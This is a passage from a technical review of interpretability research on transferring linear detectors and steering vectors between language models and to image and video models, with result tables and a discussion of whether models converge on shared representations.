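A detector and a steering vector also need different conversions when they move to another model. A steering vector is a change in an activation, so a map $M$ that carries activations to the other model carries the steering vector $\delta$ to $M\delta$. A detector has to give corresponding activations the same score, so it needs the transpose of the map that runs in the opposite direction. For example, suppose $M$ doubles the first coordinate. The steering vector $(1,1)$ becomes $(2,1)$. The detector $(1,1)$ gives the activation $(3,1)$ a score of 4. That activation becomes $(6,1)$, so the detector has to become $(0.5,1)$ to keep the score at 4. The two conversions are the same only when $M$ is a rotation.

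Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) had earlier fitted maps between models of different sizes in one family. Sadeghi and Becker point out that this work tested detectors and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so it could not show which transfers better. They transferred both between the same models, using linear maps fitted both ways on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts without concept labels. The table shows how well the transferred directions worked, as a percentage of how well the receiving model's own directions worked. The detector percentages count only performance above chance. The steering vectors are mean-difference vectors.

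| From and to | Truthfulness, detector | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, detector | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen to Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Detectors kept 81% to 91% of their performance, and steering kept less than detection in 11 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. Steering fell between these limits in nine cases, which are therefore inconclusive. The models share both the detection and steering directions in two cases, and only the detection direction in one.

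The comparison also favors detectors because their scores are close to the maximum. Suppose the receiving model's own detector is right 97% of the time and the transferred one 90%. These are 47 and 40 points above chance, so the transferred detector keeps 85%. If the detectors' outputs follow normal distributions, however, the first separates the two classes by 2.7 standard deviations and the second by 1.8, or 68% as much. Measured by separation, the transferred detectors kept 65% to 79%, and steering kept less in nine of the 12 cases.

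Part of the loss in steering may come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on new neutral texts but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The 12 cases are also not independent, because they involve only three models. A peculiarity of Gemma, for example, would affect eight of them.

Sadeghi and Becker found a similar result for a third concept when they steered models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. A model's own vector made such answers 18 to 44 percentage points more common on questions where the model's wrong answers varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more common where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Vectors from another model produced 30% to 79% of the larger increase, while detectors transferred between models kept 89% to 96% of their performance.

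A transferred vector can work even if it does not resemble the receiving model's own. The two sentiment vectors moved into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean-difference vector, but had about 70% of that vector's steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker argue that this happens because most of Gemma's vector lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment. Low similarity between two models' vectors is therefore weak evidence that the models represent a concept differently.

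### Rotating one model's words onto another's

Murphy and Brostow provide the best evidence that unrelated models share an arrangement of directions. They worked with J-lens vectors, each the direction that most raises a model's tendency to produce a particular word.

They first compared the arrangements without fitting a map. For each of 23 language models from five families, they calculated how similar the J-lens vectors of 1,456 words were to one another, then compared the resulting tables between families. The comparison score is 0 for unrelated tables and 1 for proportional ones. It rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, and was 0.002 when they shuffled the words.

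The learned layers add to this agreement, but much of it exists without them. The vectors that score words at the output reached 0.64 on their own. When those vectors were kept but all the layers were reset to random weights, J-lens vectors still reached 0.57.

The researchers then used 6,000 words to find the rotation that brings one model's vectors closest to the other's. StateBridge uses the same kind of fit to align activations with embeddings. Unlike a general linear map, a rotation cannot stretch some directions to improve the fit. When the models differ in width, it rotates only the part of the space that they can share. The researchers tested the rotation on 300 other words with 56 combinations of source and receiver. In late layers, the rotated vector made the intended word the most likely of 2,500 candidates at least about 97% of the time. It raised the word's log probability by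 17.6 on average, about as much as the receiving model's own vector did.

The often-repeated figure of 92% compares two ways of transferring a vector between models, a rotation and the best linear map. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow measured such side effects on 2,499 other words and compared those of the transferred vector with those of the receiving model's own. In late layers, the rank correlation was 0.72 with the rotation and 0.78 with the best linear map, and 0.72 is 92% of 0.78. In middle layers, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.85, which gives the same ratio. The figure therefore does not mean that a transferred vector has 92% of the effect of the receiving model's own. Most of the linear map's remaining advantage came from rescaling individual axes.

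These tests pushed the model very hard, with a vector as long as a typical activation, and measured the probabilities of next words. They don't show whether the model could still write a coherent paragraph. In a smaller test, closer to ordinary steering, the researchers made mean-difference vectors for seven character traits in four chat models and transferred them between models with a rotation fitted on activations for single words. Every trait they could test shifted in the right direction, and the transferred vectors had on average 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. This is in the same range as most of the steering results in Sadeghi and Becker's table.

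### From language models to images

The same approach works, to some extent, between language models and models that process images. In one test, Murphy and Brostow used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from a text-only Llama model to Qwen3-VL, a language model that can answer questions about pictures. They subtracted Llama's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", rotated the difference, and added it to Qwen3-VL's activations for a photo of a dog. Qwen3-VL then answered that the photo showed an elephant.

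When they applied the vector to only one half of a picture of two dogs, the model usually reported the new object in that half alone. It did so in 92% of tests with different pairs of objects, compared with 90% when that half actually showed the new object. The vector did more than make one word more likely, because the steered model also answered questions about the object's properties, such as whether it had legs or could fly, as if it were looking at the new object. Its answers fit the new object on 74% of the questions that distinguish the two objects, compared with 6% without steering.

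The table compares rotated vectors with the best linear map and with the receiver's own vectors.

| Receiver and measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| Image generator draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Image classifier, rise in the target's score | 3.1 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| Language model, rise in the target's score (vector from an image classifier) | 3.1 | 3.7 | 15.7 |

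Qwen3-VL and the image generator, SDXL, learned from images paired with text, so their training had already connected the two. The image classifiers are a better test of independent agreement because they learned to sort photos into 1,000 numbered categories without seeing any text. Vectors transferred in the right direction both ways for all 437 combinations of classifier and language model, but their effect was only 20% to 23% as large as that of the receiver's own vectors. About two-thirds of the rise went equally to closely related categories. Steering towards one breed of dog, for example, would mostly raise the scores of dogs in general.

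Video classifiers agreed more closely with one another. A single rotation, fitted on some actions, made the receiving classifier switch to the intended action in 48% to 68% of clips. When the researchers shuffled the pairs, the rate was at most 0.2%. This worked even between transformers and a network with a quite different design.

The agreement failed in other image models. Murphy and Brostow added a simple classifier to DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels. The resulting J-lens vectors agreed with those of language models less well than when the image models' layers had random weights, and larger versions of the models did worse. The image models' activations, however, did agree with those of language models. In image encoders trained to match pictures with captions, the agreement came from the part that processes text. Murphy and Brostow conclude that a model has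 to be trained end to end towards words or categories for its J-lens vectors to agree with those of language models. But the vectors of a video model that had also learned without labels did agree once it had a larger trained classifier, so the exact condition remains unclear.

### Are models converging?

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that models trained on different data move towards a shared representation of the world as they grow. Murphy and Brostow extend the hypothesis to how changes in models' activations affect their output. They suggest that models come to represent the same relations among concepts because they all learn about the same world.

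If separately trained models arrange their vectors similarly, as Murphy and Brostow suggest, their mathematics explains why a rotation is the right map between them. Two sets of vectors with the same lengths and angles can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the more closely the two models' arrangements match, the better a rotation works. The mathematics does not explain why the arrangements should be similar, and Murphy and Brostow leave testing their suggestion to future work.

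Their own data give only limited support to the idea that models become more alike as they get larger. Agreement between language models rose with size up to about a billion parameters and then leveled off. Gemma 3 models had lower agreement with the other families at every size.

Similar training data could also produce similar arrangements, since language models from different companies learn from much of the same text. When Murphy and Brostow removed the effect of which words tend to occur together, agreement fell only from 0.78 to 0.72, so simple word statistics explain little of the agreement. More complex patterns in the shared text could explain more. The image classifiers did not read any text, but people chose their categories using a dictionary-like database of English words, so human concepts shaped both kinds of model.

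### How much of the success belongs to the map

Every successful transfer in these studies relied on data that matched points in one model with points in the other. Wu and colleagues used shared tokens as anchors, and Lee and colleagues fitted their map to 100,000 tokens. Sadeghi and Becker ran the same texts through both models, and Murphy and Brostow matched words with each other or with the names of image categories. These vectors therefore pass the fifth working test, transfer to other models, only in its weaker version, which permits an alignment map.

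Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps without labels for which statements were true, and Murphy and Brostow tested words they had left out of the fit. Shuffling the matched pairs also removed nearly all of the effect. The maps must therefore rely on something the models have in common, rather than simply containing the answers. But fitting the maps required knowing which points correspond, and in most cases shared words or texts were used to match them.

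Matched data may not be necessary. Murphy and Brostow mention Conneau and colleagues, who aligned the word vectors of two human languages without a list of translations. If two arrangements of vectors are similar and irregular enough, one can match them by shape alone, as one can fit a map of a coastline to a photograph without place names. Transferring a steering vector this way between unrelated language models would be stronger evidence than any of the results above. It would still require a fitted mapping between the models, whereas even an unreadable text prompt can be given to another model unchanged.

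Most of the transferred directions were also derived from language. Each J-lens vector corresponds to a word, and the vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and character traits came from texts that people had labeled or requested. To make a second model prefer "elephant", one can calculate that model's own J-lens vector for the word or put the word in the prompt. The transfers are interesting mainly because they show that models arrange familiar concepts in similar ways.

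Soft prompts are a partial exception, since gradient descent finds their vectors without starting from a description. But they lost much of their accuracy in Wu and colleagues' tests, even with 8,192 anchors. Every task in those tests also had a simple English name, such as "place of birth". A harder test would start with a vector that nobody has described well, such as the one behind Gemma's dramatic literary style or one from Mack and Turner's search without a named target. Researchers could move it to an unrelated model using a map fitted on neutral text, then ask readers who don't know its origin whether it changes the writing in the same way.
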